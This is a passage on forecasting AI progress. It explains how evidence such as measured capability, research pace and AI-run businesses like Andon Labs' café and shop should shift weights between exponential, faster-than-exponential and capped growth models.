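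Forecasters should write down in advance which results would change their minds. Suppose that a year from now capability in the worked example measures 8, exactly on the exponential, with a typical measurement error of a factor of 1.5. The faster model predicted about 15, so its weight falls from 20% to 8%. The model with a ceiling of 30 predicted 6.5, which is too close to 8 to count against it, and its weight stays at about 20%. A year of steady progress is thus real evidence against an explosion and practically none against a low ceiling. If capability measures 64 after two years, the weight on a ceiling of 30 drops below 1%. (These figures treat the doubling time as known. If it is uncertain, the weights shift less.)

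A single new AI model should seldom change the weights much. Wiblin noted in July that Anthropic's Mythos had brought six months of progress in three, but that its successor seemed to return to the old pace. He suggested that Anthropic had trained a much larger model earlier than expected, and warned that he was relying on two data points. But later internal models pointed to a lasting acceleration. The faster-than-exponential model should gain much more weight only if the doubling time keeps shrinking over several generations of AI models, on the same tasks and without a matching increase in computing power.

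Several of the disagreements that Wiblin considers most important could also produce useful evidence:

| Observation | What should change |
|---|---|
| AI does most research at a leading company, but the pace only doubles because chips are scarce | Less weight on faster-than-exponential growth |
| The pace rises tenfold with the same chips | Much more weight on it |
| Training on coding and mathematics also improves skills that a computer can't score | Less weight on a low ceiling for judgment |
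| Growth in computing power slows around 2030 and capability slows by more than the inputs explain | More weight on a nearby ceiling |
| AI improves at untidy work as fast as at benchmark tasks | A shorter doubling time for real work |

Untidy work is the hardest of these to measure, and Wiblin knows of no test that shows whether the gap between AI's performance on it and on tidy tasks is growing or shrinking. Two real businesses that the company Andon Labs has put under AI management are among the better attempts. The café in Stockholm went from $18,000 in the bank to $2,000 in two months, and its AI manager ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. The shop in San Francisco lost $30,000 in about three months, mostly on rent. Many new businesses run by people also fail, so these losses alone don't show how far behind AI is. But Wiblin says that if such shops began to compete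 profitably with human managers, he would see it as a big sign that AI was close to doing whole jobs.
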